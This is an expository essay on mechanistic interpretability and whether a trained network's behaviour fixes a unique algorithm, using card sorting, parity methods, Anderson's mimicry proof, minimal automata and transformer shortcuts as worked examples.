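# One algorithm or many: multiple solutions to the same task and the interpretation of learned systems

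## Tasks, algorithms and trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers take a model that already does something well, such as adding numbers or completing sentences, and look for the procedure it uses. Different procedures can produce the same behaviour, a problem much older than neural networks. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a network's answers alone which procedure it uses, even if they have thought of one that would produce those answers.

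A trained network has no programmer we can ask which algorithm it uses, as we could with ordinary software. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the usual vocabulary for separating what a system does from how it does it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises his three levels. The computational level concerns which problem the system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves it, and the implementational level how the solution exists physically.

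A task is a required relation between inputs and outputs over a stated set of inputs, and an algorithm is a procedure with definite intermediate steps that carries out the task. In sorting cards, for example, the task is to take any hand one could deal and return the same cards from lowest to highest. The task leaves the steps in between open, so different algorithms can carry it out. Suppose the hand is 7, 2, 9, 4. One player works from left to right and inserts each card into its place among the cards already handled (insertion sort). Another repeatedly finds the lowest remaining card and lays it at the end of a new row (selection sort). Both finish with 2, 4, 7, 9, but after two steps the first player has put 2 and 7 in order, while the second has laid out 2 and 4. An observer can therefore tell the algorithms apart by looking at the cards partway through, but not by looking at the finished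 row.

The implementation is whatever physically runs the algorithm. Fingers can perform insertion sort, and so can a computer chip.

The levels are not completely independent. An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four "nearly independent" levels, including an extra one for how an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. Marr and Poggio held that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms available. For example, a player with no table to lay cards on will probably not use selection sort.

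Not everyone accepts Marr's division. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes rival schemes that separate an algorithm from the cognitive architecture on which it runs, and adds that neural networks make algorithm and implementation harder to distinguish. For trained networks, it is safer to think of descriptions as lying on a continuous scale of detail, from individual numbers inside the network up to an abstract procedure. Marr's levels are useful points on that scale.

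### How a network gets its intermediate steps

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It is organized in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

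Between these multiplications comes a simple nonlinear step. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Without some such step, a stack of layers would amount to a single large multiplication and could compute very little. A basic block, known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, computes

W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the incoming list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are further adjustable numbers.

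Most current language models are transformers, which add two ingredients. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a token, that is, a word or a piece of one. Attention lets the computation at one position in a text draw on other positions: each attention head (a model has many) works out how much weight to give each available position and brings in a mixture of information in those proportions. Attention heads and MLPs all add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. If one leaves aside some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer ℓ as

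h_ℓ = h₀ + Σₖ₌₁…ℓ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ)

where h₀ is the embedded input and each term in the sum is what one block added. Because the state is a sum, researchers can ask how much each part contributed to it. At the end the model turns the total into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and a higher score means a more probable token.

Training starts with random initialisation, in which a program sets the weights to random numbers, so the outputs are useless at first. The program then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over many examples. In the standard set-up, the error depends only on the final output. A network that learns to sort cards would receive pairs such as "7, 2, 9, 4" and "2, 4, 7, 9". Neither player's halfway row appears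 in the data or affects the error. The engineers choose the number of layers, the examples and the training method, all of which affect what the network can learn, but they don't specify the intermediate steps, which result from the weight adjustments.

The algorithm a network learns is known in a trivial sense, since anyone with the weights can write out every multiplication. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this full trace of the computation on a given input the straightforward explanation. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output, but it is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) makes a similar point about Marr's levels, which apply to a trained network only trivially until someone interprets it. Before that, one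 can only point to the embeddings as the representations and to the whole run from input to output as the algorithm. Researchers want a shorter description that is still true of the network. Such a description has to leave things out, and much of the later trouble over uniqueness begins with the choice of what to omit.

### What researchers do to a trained model

The usual first step is to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for this work, defines a circuit as the part causally responsible for a behaviour, "the small mechanism the model actually uses". This implies that there is one such part to find. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines a circuit as a set of components and interactions that jointly contribute to a behaviour and can serve as a description of the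 mechanism. This definition is the safer one to start from because it allows several descriptions.

Researchers test which components matter by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and checking what changes. The crudest version sets the component's activations to zero, and a less disruptive one sets them to their average. Either can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so a drop in performance may reflect the unusual state as much as the component's importance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that resampling ablation avoids this problem by inserting the activation from a different input of the same kind, but it requires suitable pairs of inputs.

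Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. A standard test case is indirect object identification, in which a language model has to work out who receives something. Given "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to", the model should continue with "Anna". If the second "Tom" becomes "Anna", the right continuation becomes "Tom". The experimenter runs the model on the first sentence (the clean run) and on the altered sentence (the corrupted run), and saves the activations. A third run uses the clean sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites one component with its saved value from the corrupted run. The measure M is usually the logit difference, here the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Tom". The importance of the component is

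s = M(clean run) − M(patched run)

so if the difference falls from 4 to 1, the component scores 3.

The card players show why interference reveals more than watching does. Both get the same result on every ordinary hand, but changing one card partway through can make their results differ. If we stop both after two steps and replace the 9, which neither has handled yet, with a 3, the player using insertion sort puts the 3 and then the 4 in order and ends with 2, 3, 4, 7. The player using selection sort has already laid down 2 and 4, so adds the 3 and then the 7 and ends with 2, 4, 3, 7.

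Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted run. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces what the full model does. It is usually partial, and they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. *CircuitKIT* reports several checks side by side because the choice of ablation can change the conclusion about a circuit and can reverse the ranking of the methods that find circuits.

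A circuit identifies only where in a network a computation happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Its example is a vision model that recognises rectangles. Some parts of the model might detect edges, others right angles, and a last part might check that there are four right angles. The explanation is that procedure plus a mapping that specifies which activations count as "right angle here". Some researchers find the circuit first and then interpret its parts. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like its variables. The theory of causal abstraction defines this match precisely.

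### Three different counts

"Is there one algorithm or are there many?" can mean three things, and the answers come from different kinds of evidence.

- Possible solutions: all the algorithms that would solve a task under stated constraints. One counts these by reasoning about the task, without training anything.
- Learned solutions: the algorithms that networks trained on the task in fact come to use. Counting them takes many trained networks and a way to compare their insides.
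- Fitting explanations: the descriptions of one trained network that pass a stated test of correctness. Here the network stays fixed and only the description varies.

Many algorithms can sort cards, as any programming textbook shows, but trained networks could still all learn the same one. If a hundred networks started from different random initialisations and training pushed them all towards insertion sort, selection sort would still be a valid way to sort cards, but it would not describe how any of those networks work. Researchers discuss whether networks converge in this way under the name "universality". Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find recurring patterns across models that support the weak form, but less support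 for the strong form because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile.

The third count can be large even when the second is one, because the test may be too weak to distinguish a true description from a false one. If the test only checks whether a description gives the right final row, insertion sort and selection sort both pass for every trained sorting network, including one that uses neither. A stricter test, like the swapped 9, may rule one of them out. Méloux and colleagues borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics to mean that exactly one explanation passes a test.

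However, two different descriptions of a network can both be true. For example, one might say that it sorts by insertion, while another lists the multiplications involved. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, because a researcher can choose coarser or finer variables and the circuit counts as a trivial interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues therefore count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

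Some inferences between the counts hold. If a task has only one possible solution, every network that solves the task must have learned it. If two different algorithms both reproduce a network that solves the task, the task has at least two possible solutions. Neither inference works in reverse, and the number of algorithms that a population of networks has learned cannot be inferred from the number of explanations that fit one network. Researchers have disputed all three counts for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes much of the confusion over universality to comparisons that ignore the level of abstraction.

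One network may run several procedures in parallel, which is easy to mistake for having several competing explanations of the network. Since every component adds to the same residual stream, two groups of attention heads could each work out by different means that the answer is "Anna", and each could raise the score for that name. The correct explanation of such a network includes both procedures, so "many" describes the network itself rather than uncertainty about how it works. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours do depend on redundant pathways, which makes it hard to tell whether a computation that researchers have found produces a behaviour alone or only contributes to it. Redundancy also makes the simplest experiment less informative. If either group of heads can produce the answer alone, ablating one of them may barely change the output, and a researcher who tests the groups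 one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

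## Why a breakdown into subtasks shows only one sufficient way

Researchers who want to know how a network does a task often begin by asking how they would do it themselves. They divide the task into subtasks, then search the network for a part that carries out each one. This breakdown gives them something specific to look for, but until they look inside the network, it shows only that the task can be done this way.

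### The argument in steps

Call the task T and the proposed subtasks S₁ to Sₙ.

1. Any system that carries out S₁ to Sₙ in the right order does T.
2. This leaves open whether a system could also do T by carrying out different subtasks.
3. The model does T.
4. From these facts alone, it does not follow that the model carries out S₁ to Sₙ.

Concluding that a model carries out S₁ to Sₙ because it succeeds at T is affirming the consequent, which means reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Rain makes a street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it has rained, because a street cleaner may have passed. We can validly infer that a model that fails at T cannot be carrying out all of S₁ to Sₙ correctly.

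The mistake is harder to spot in a real analysis, such as one of the earlier sentence in which Anna and Tom have lunch and Tom hands over the bill. An analyst might solve it by picking out the names, noticing that "Tom" occurs twice, discarding it and giving the name that is left. Since those subtasks are enough to get the answer, and the model gets the answer, the analyst might conclude that the model must have a part that detects the repeated name. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A model could instead find out who hands over the bill and name the other person, without ever registering the repetition. If every test sentence mentioned the recipient first, a model that copied the first name would also score perfectly. People often make the same mistake when they say "need", as in "to solve this, the network needs to work out which name is repeated".

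### Five ways to find a parity

The parity of a row of bits is 1 if the row contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The row 1, 0, 1, 1 has three ones, so its parity is 1. At least five methods give that answer.

- Running flip: start with 0, read the bits from left to right, and flip the stored value whenever the bit is 1.
- Pairing: compare the bits two at a time, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then compare the results in the same way.
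- Counting: count the ones, divide by 2 and keep the remainder.
- Multiplying signs: turn each 0 into +1 and each 1 into −1, multiply them all together, and read −1 as odd and +1 as even.
- Table: store the right answer for each of the sixteen possible rows and look it up.

| Method | Intermediate values for 1, 0, 1, 1 | Steps | Memory besides the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running flip | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Four updates, one after another | One bit |
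| Pairing | 1 and 0, then 1 | Three comparisons, in two rounds if both pairs are handled at once | Two bits |
| Counting | 1, 1, 2, 3, then remainder 1 | Four additions and a division | A counter that can reach 4 (three bits) |
| Multiplying signs | Signs −1, +1, −1, −1; running products −1, −1, +1, −1 | Four translations, four multiplications starting from +1, and a translation back | One sign |
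| Table | None | One lookup | Sixteen stored answers |

The methods agree on all sixteen rows, so an observer who tests every row still cannot tell which method produced the outputs. More input–output data would not help, because no untested inputs remain.

But the methods use different subtasks. Pairing finds the parity of the last two bits (here 0), which the running flip never does. After three bits, the counter holds 2, while the running flip holds 0, as it would if it had seen no ones. Many people would count the ones to find a parity, but an analyst who concluded that a solver has to count would be wrong about four of the five methods.

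For a longer row of twenty bits, the table needs 1,048,576 entries and the counter needs five bits, but the running flip still needs only one bit. A memory limit could therefore rule out the table, though that limit would be an extra premise about the solver rather than part of the task.

### From possible to actual explanations

In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosophers of mind Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made a related argument for multiple realisation, the thesis that physically different systems can be in the same mental state. A human and an octopus might both be in pain, despite their very different nervous systems. Multiple realisation concerns the same function in different materials, like insertion sort performed by fingers or by a chip. The sufficiency argument applies one level higher, since different procedures can do the same task even in the same material. Simon's *On the Forms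 of Mental Representation* gives an example from plane geometry. To find out whether one line in a figure crosses another, a solver can prove a theorem, write the points as coordinates and solve two simultaneous equations, or draw the figure and look.

Functional analysis turned decomposition into a general account of explanation, in which a complex ability is explained by showing how simpler abilities, suitably organised, would add up to it. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver places Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, among the philosophers who describe explanation as showing how teams of less capable subsystems could produce the behaviour, and then breaking those subsystems down in turn. Craver finds this helpful as a first description of work in cognitive neuroscience and molecular biology, but he objects that it does not distinguish subsystems that would produce the ability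 from those that do produce it. He reads Cummins as sometimes writing as if any series of steps from input to output were an explanation, and at other times requiring the steps to end in neurological mechanisms.

Craver distinguishes how-possibly models from how-actually models. A how-possibly model is a loosely constrained conjecture about how a set of parts could produce a phenomenon, while a how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that in fact produce it. How-plausibly models fall in between, and fit what researchers already know about the parts to a greater or lesser degree. One of his examples is multiplication with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales. Sliding one stick along the other adds two lengths, and because log a + log b = log ab, the sum of the lengths gives the product of the numbers. This method gives correct answers, but most people don't multiply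 that way.

Craver's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Part of it gives the current that sodium ions carry across the cell membrane:

G_Na · m³h · (V − V_Na)

Here G_Na is the membrane's maximum sodium conductance, (V − V_Na) is the voltage driving the ions, and m³h is the fraction of that conductance available at a given moment. One can read m³h as a mechanism. Three particles must be in place, each with probability m, and a fourth must not be blocking the way, with probability h. Multiplying these probabilities gives m³h. Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind, but they denied that the success of their equations was evidence for it. They could have used one variable for sodium, but chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. They wrote that equations "of very different form" would probably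 have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well.

Later researchers isolated the ion channels and worked out how these proteins open and close to let ions through. Parts of the equations correspond to features of the channels, though not perfectly, and Craver calls the match fortuitous. A decomposition chosen for convenience can thus be partly right. Biologists learned this by examining the channels, and could not have learned it from how well the equations fit in 1952.

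The same distinction arises in the debate over whether language models explain human language. Some linguists argue that the models' success without built-in grammatical rules makes theories of innate grammar obsolete. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, object that this success shows a possible way to achieve linguistic competence but doesn't establish that people achieve it that way. The inference from machines to people has the same gap as the analyst's inference in the other direction.

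If somebody claims that Y is impossible without X, one credible case of Y without X counts against the claim, even if it shows only a possible route. Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can provide such cases against claims about what language learning requires, although the studies they review disagree on how well the models handle the harder constructions. Likewise, the running flip proves that a solver can find a parity without counting, though it is no evidence about how a particular network finds one.

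### Anderson's proof

The psychologist John Anderson gave the argument a mathematical form during a dispute about mental images. One side held that people store visual information in something like a picture, and the other that they store it as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. The dispute was already about sufficiency. In *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images*, Kosslyn complained that artificial-intelligence researchers argued that propositions were sufficient and resisted the idea that the human mind also uses other representations.

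Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that neither side's experiments could decide the matter. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and a theorist can make up for a change in one by changing the other.

His proof divides the path from stimulus to response into three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. A transformation, T, turns that state into another, and decoding, D, turns the result into a response R. (T here is an operation and no longer the task.) So

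R = D(T(E(S)))

Now take a second theory with a different kind of internal state. Suppose that a function f translates each state of the first theory into exactly one state of the second, that f⁻¹ translates it back, and that both are computable. Give the second theory these operations, reading each from right to left:

E* = f E
T* = f T f⁻¹
D* = D f⁻¹

The second theory then encodes the stimulus into its own format. To transform a state, it translates the state back, applies the original transformation and translates the result forward again. Its response is

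D*(T*(E*(S))) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D(T(E(S)))

because each f⁻¹ cancels the f beside it. The responses are the same for every stimulus.

Two of the parity methods are related in this way. Let f turn 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. The running flip's values 1, 1, 0, 1 become −1, −1, +1, −1, which are the running products of the signs. On reading a 1, the running flip changes its stored bit. Anderson's recipe for the matching operation is to turn the sign into a bit, flip the bit and turn it back into a sign, but multiplying the sign by −1 gives the same result in one step. He noted that, in general, his formula guarantees that a mimicking process exists but doesn't show whether a simpler one also exists.

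Anderson's example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. An imagery model might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored grid. A propositional model might store statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with statements about how the whole letter is tilted. It would change the tilt in small steps and then compare the statements with a stored set. A more tilted letter takes more steps in both models. Anderson thought it was no more arbitrary to assume that the number for the tilt changes gradually than to assume that a picture rotates gradually.

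The proof requires that the translation f never merge states that the first theory keeps separate, a condition Anderson calls the preservation of internal distinctions. Translating the counter's states into those of the running flip breaks this condition, because counts of 1 and 3 both become 1. The running flip therefore cannot follow the counter state by state, even though the two agree on every parity. Its state also does not determine how many ones there were.

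Anderson thought psychology could make progress despite this. A theory with many equivalents is still testable, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes the equivalents. He thought producing any model that fitted all the results on imagery would be a bigger achievement than choosing between pictures and propositions.

### What any solver must keep apart

The best reply to the sufficiency argument is that its logic is valid, but the alternatives are more constrained than they seem. Some intermediate results may be unavoidable, because any solver has to distinguish inputs that need different outputs.

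A version of this has a short proof. Let s(x) be the complete state of a solver at some moment when its input is x, including everything later steps can still use. Let g be the rest of the computation, so that the output is g(s(x)). If two inputs x and y led to the same complete state, g would give them the same output. So if the task requires different outputs for x and y, then s(x) ≠ s(y).

A solver of the parity task that reads the bits one at a time and cannot go back must carry the parity of the bits read so far in some form. Suppose it has read either 1, 0 or 1, 1, and the remaining bits are 1, 1 in both cases. The whole row is then either 1, 0, 1, 1, with parity 1, or 1, 1, 1, 1, with parity 0. The solver must give different answers after reading the same remaining bits, so its state after the first two bits must differ between the two cases. The same reasoning holds for any odd beginning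 and any even beginning.

"In some form" may mean that the solver holds a bit, a sign or a count, or that it has only copied the two bits it has read. The copied bits distinguish odd beginnings from even ones, even though the solver has not yet computed any parity. Holding information from which a result could be computed therefore doesn't show that the solver has carried out the subtask of computing it. The proof also leaves open whether inputs with the same parity share a state. The running flip reaches the same state after 1, 0 as after 0, 1, while a solver that copies the bits reaches different states.

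The reading order also matters. A solver that uses pairing can start with the last two bits, and the table uses the whole row at once, so neither ever has to be in a state that depends only on the first two bits. In a neural network, the requirement applies to the complete state at a given layer, so one attention head or MLP can lose a distinction if the rest of the residual stream preserves it.

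The reply shows that a task implies something about what happens inside a solver, because the solver must preserve certain distinctions. But a list of subtasks is a much stronger claim. Additional constraints sometimes make it possible to prove that only one solution remains.

### Timing, errors and neural data

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Frederick Hayes-Roth of the RAND Corporation argued that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions and listed five fallacies. One was the belief that an invertible function, Anderson's f, relates the corresponding states of rival theories. Hayes-Roth held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively and that theories of picture-like images apparently differ from their rivals in this way. His objection to f is a good one, because the proof establishes nothing without such a function, as the counter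 and the running flip show, but it does not apply to theories whose states do correspond one to one. Anderson answered Hayes-Roth and another critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

Pylyshyn relied on finer measurements. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that if two programs produce the same behaviour, evidence favouring one of them must bear indirectly on the states between input and output. Pylyshyn thought the main such evidence was "relative complexity evidence", such as which inputs take longer than others. He used it to judge whether a program was "strongly equivalent" to a person, meaning that both used the same algorithm. In the parity example, going from four bits to eight doubles the running flip's updates from four to eight. Pairing goes from two rounds to three if it handles all the pairs in a round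 at once, and the table still needs one lookup. Timing could therefore distinguish these methods, provided that each operation always takes the same time.

Anderson disputed that proviso. His mimicking theory passes through a matching series of states, so it also reproduces response times if it can carry out its translations and transformations fast enough. Similarly, someone could defend the running flip against response-time evidence by supposing that its updates speed up on longer rows. Anderson admitted that such suppositions have drawbacks. Some of Cooper's results suggested that people match shapes equally fast however complex the shapes are, but take longer over more complex verbal material. A theory with only one code could mimic this by assuming that the mind holds back some processing power when dealing with words. Anderson called that assumption "outrageously inefficient". He concluded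 that researchers might one day use parsimony and efficiency to determine whether people have one code or several, but not what kind of code each one is.

Response times are of little use for most trained networks. A standard network performs the same multiplications for every input of a given length, so it takes as long on an easy row as on a hard one.

Mistakes can be more informative. On rows of four bits, a faulty counter that cannot go past 3 would get only 1, 1, 1, 1 wrong, and a table with one misprint could make the same mistake. On rows of six bits, the counter would fail whenever there are four or six ones, which is sixteen rows out of sixty-four. A table with sixteen separate misprints could still match this pattern, but a single fault in the counter would explain all of it.

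Real error data seldom point to a single account of the process. Cooper and Peter Podgorny asked people to recognise polygons with between 6 and 24 points among slightly altered versions. People were no slower with the complex polygons and made no more errors, which seemed to show that they took in each shape whole. Anderson noticed that the altered versions of complex polygons had more points out of place, so people could have remembered a smaller share of those polygons' points and done just as well. The error rates fitted both accounts, and he proposed to distinguish them by moving the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon.

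Anderson accepted that watching the brain operate on pictures or on propositions would settle which it uses, but he did not think physiologists had come close to doing so. Supporters of imagery pointed to evidence that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at linguistic ones. Anderson replied that a brain could store everything as propositions and still keep the visual ones on the right and the verbal ones on the left. It could also keep the procedures for each kind of task on different sides.

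Brain imaging has since improved greatly, but Hauk and Tschentscher (2013) concluded in *The Body of Evidence* that it had so far failed to separate representation from process, just as behavioural data had. They reviewed research on whether the brain's movement areas help people understand words such as "kick". These areas become active, but the activity fits at least four accounts. The word may activate them without involving any abstract concept, or it may activate them before the concept, after it or at the same time. Magnetic stimulation provides better evidence, because researchers disturb an area and measure the effect on performance. This can show that the area contributes to understanding, but not necessarily what it contributes.

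Researchers can patch any activation in a trained network, which nobody can do in a living human brain. In a network that computes parities, they could look for a state that tracks the parity of the last two bits, change it and see whether the answer changes too. If it does, that favours pairing over the running flip, which has no such state. The same kind of experiment cannot distinguish the running flip from the multiplication of signs. Each state of one method has a counterpart in the other, so flipping a stored bit has the same effect on the answer as reversing a stored sign.

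## How constraints reduce the number of possible solutions

The methods for finding a parity form a set, and a constraint removes some of them. Let C be a class of systems, such as all transformers with six layers of a given width, and let S(R) be the systems in C that meet a requirement R. A system that meets two requirements must meet each of them, so

S(R₁ and R₂) = S(R₁) ∩ S(R₂) ⊆ S(R₁)

Adding a requirement therefore never enlarges the set of solutions, though it may leave it unchanged. This holds only while C stays the same. If engineers add a requirement and also double the number of layers, the new class contains systems that the old one did not, so there may be more solutions than before.

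### What different constraints remove

One constraint is to require correct answers on more inputs, which removes only the solutions that fail on the new inputs. For example, a variant of the running flip flips its stored bit on every 0 instead of every 1. It is right on every row of four bits, because a row of four with an odd number of ones also has an odd number of zeros. On 1, 0, 1 it flips once and gives a parity of 1, but the row has two ones, so the correct parity is 0. Adding rows of three bits therefore removes this variant, but adding all the rows of six bits would not, because it is right on every row of even length.

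Biologists use the term degeneracy for a similar phenomenon, in which structurally different systems, or parts of one system, perform the same function. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) argues that counting such solutions doesn't show whether they are interchangeable, and that researchers have to test them under conditions that weren't used to select them. In one of its examples, two circuits in the crab's gastric mill do the same job under normal conditions and remain indistinguishable under one disturbance, but behave differently under another.

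Requiring a system to do several tasks at once also narrows the set of solutions, since the system must solve all of them. A solver that has to report both the parity of the number of ones and whether that number is divisible by three cannot rely on the running flip alone, because one stored bit does not hold enough information. It could keep a full count or run two small machines side by side. Similarly, Méloux and colleagues found that fewer explanations fitted a small network once it had learned more logic gates.

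Limits on a network's width and depth rule out different methods. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) compares the width and depth that several methods need to process a row of symbols. A network with very few layers could store every answer in a table, but its width would have to grow with the number of possible rows, which for 100 bits is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A limit on width therefore rules out the table. With ten layers that each look up the effect of ten bits, a width of around 2¹⁰ = 1,024 might be enough. A network that handles one bit per layer can be very narrow but needs 100 layers, so a limit on depth rules it out.

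Noise removes solutions that cannot recover from errors. Suppose that each update of the running flip goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The final answer is right only if the number of errors is even, which for n bits has probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

If a solver tracks parity with a single stored bit, and that bit has a 1% chance of being flipped by error at each of 100 steps, its final answer is right about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the solver keeps three copies of the bit and resets all three to the majority value after every step, its accuracy rises to about 97%, provided that the voting never fails. Requiring 90% accuracy would therefore rule out the single-bit solver but allow the three-copy version. It would also allow many other solutions with built-in redundancy, which ablation can miss.

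Researchers can also require the smallest system that works. Unlike the other constraints, whether a system meets this one depends on what else is in the class. Several systems may tie for smallest and have nothing else in common, but for machines that read symbols in order, there is provably only one smallest system.

### The smallest machine that reads from left to right

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states. It starts in one of them and reads a sequence of symbols one at a time, without going back. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to, and the state it ends in determines whether it outputs yes or no.

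The logicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode showed in the late 1950s how to find the smallest finite automaton for a task. Two beginnings u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w (including an empty one), the complete rows uw and vw need the same answer. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can do the task exactly when the equivalent beginnings form a finite number of classes. If there are k classes, the smallest automaton has k states, and any two automata with k states that do the task are identical except for the names of their states.

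The proof builds on the earlier argument about what a solver must keep apart.

1. By that argument, the machine must be in different states after any two beginnings that are not equivalent. It therefore has at least k states.
2. If it has exactly k states, each class occupies exactly one of them, because no state is left over for a class to occupy a second.
3. The rest of the machine is then fixed. It starts in the state for the empty row, and if it is in the state for u and reads a symbol a, it must move to the state for ua. It answers yes in a state if the rows that lead there need a yes.

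For parity, prefixes with an even number of ones form one class and those with an odd number form the other. So k = 2, and the smallest machine has two states. It stays in its current state on a 0 and switches on a 1. The states can be labeled 0 and 1 or +1 and −1, so flipping a bit at each 1 and multiplying by −1 at each 1 are the same machine under this theorem. This is also why patching could not distinguish them.

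The result depends on all of its conditions. If the machine doesn't have to be the smallest possible, a four-state counter that goes back to 0 after reaching 3 also solves the task. If the task covers only rows of four bits, the machine that flips on every 0 is a second two-state solution.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not determine how the machine is built. For example, the smallest machine that decides whether the number of ones is divisible by six has six states. An engineer could build it as one counter that returns to 0 after 5, or as two counters side by side, one returning to 0 after 1 and the other after 2. Each position of the large counter corresponds to one pair of positions of the small ones (4 corresponds to 0 and 1), so the two designs are the same automaton with differently named states, but a researcher who found two separate counters inside a network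 would still want to report them.

### Shortcuts for a network that sees the whole row

A transformer does not have to read a sequence of symbols in order, because its attention heads can draw on many positions at once. It usually has far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols, so it cannot use one layer per symbol. Liu and colleagues asked how such a network could still reproduce what an automaton does. They define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

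The general construction treats each symbol as an instruction. In the parity task, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep", so the row 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes flip, keep, flip, flip. The first two instructions combine into a flip and the last two into a keep. Combining those two results gives a flip, which changes the starting value 0 to 1. This is the pairing method described in terms of instructions. It works for every finite automaton because the combined effect of the instructions does not depend on which neighbours one combines first. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length, so 100 symbols take seven rounds of combining.

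Parity has an even shallower solution that uses only one transformer layer. Attention adds up the ones at all positions at once, and the MLP then computes whether the total is odd or even. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate a large family of automata, which they call solvable, with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length of the input. Other tasks, such as tracking how five objects are rearranged, have no such solution of reasonable width unless two classes of circuits that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The same limit on depth can therefore leave several solutions to one task and probably none to another.

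To test whether training reaches such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. They used at most a million training sequences, far too few for the networks to memorise every possible sequence. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of new sequences of the same kind right.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that the networks used the constructions from their proofs, and they examined the internal workings of only a few. For parity, the evidence about how the networks compute the answer comes mostly from their mistakes. The training rows averaged equal proportions of ones and zeros, and accuracy fell as the proportion of ones in the test rows moved away from a half. It also fell on rows whose number of ones was rare in training. A network that counts the ones first would fail in this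 way if its MLP had learned separately whether each total is odd or even. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state one symbol at a time, made no mistakes on the same tests, and neither did transformers that they trained to write out intermediate steps and to favour recent positions.

Later work identified the mechanisms more directly. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. Some models combined the swaps in groups, much as in the construction by Liu and colleagues. Others first worked out whether the rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined groups to find the right one. The two mechanisms performed differently on unfamiliar inputs, and training models on another task first could steer them towards either. *The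 Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) likewise gives pairing as an alternative to storing a running parity, and describes such alternatives as common in practice. The two-state machine is thus unique only under a reading order that transformers do not have to follow.

### The contravariance principle

Parity is an easy task. Harder tasks may have fewer solutions, and those solutions may be more alike. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021; journal version 2024), which examines when an artificial network can help explain a brain. Many networks can distinguish two simple shapes on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Cao and Yamins argue that because primates also recognise objects well, a network that passes the harder test is more likely to resemble the primate visual system.

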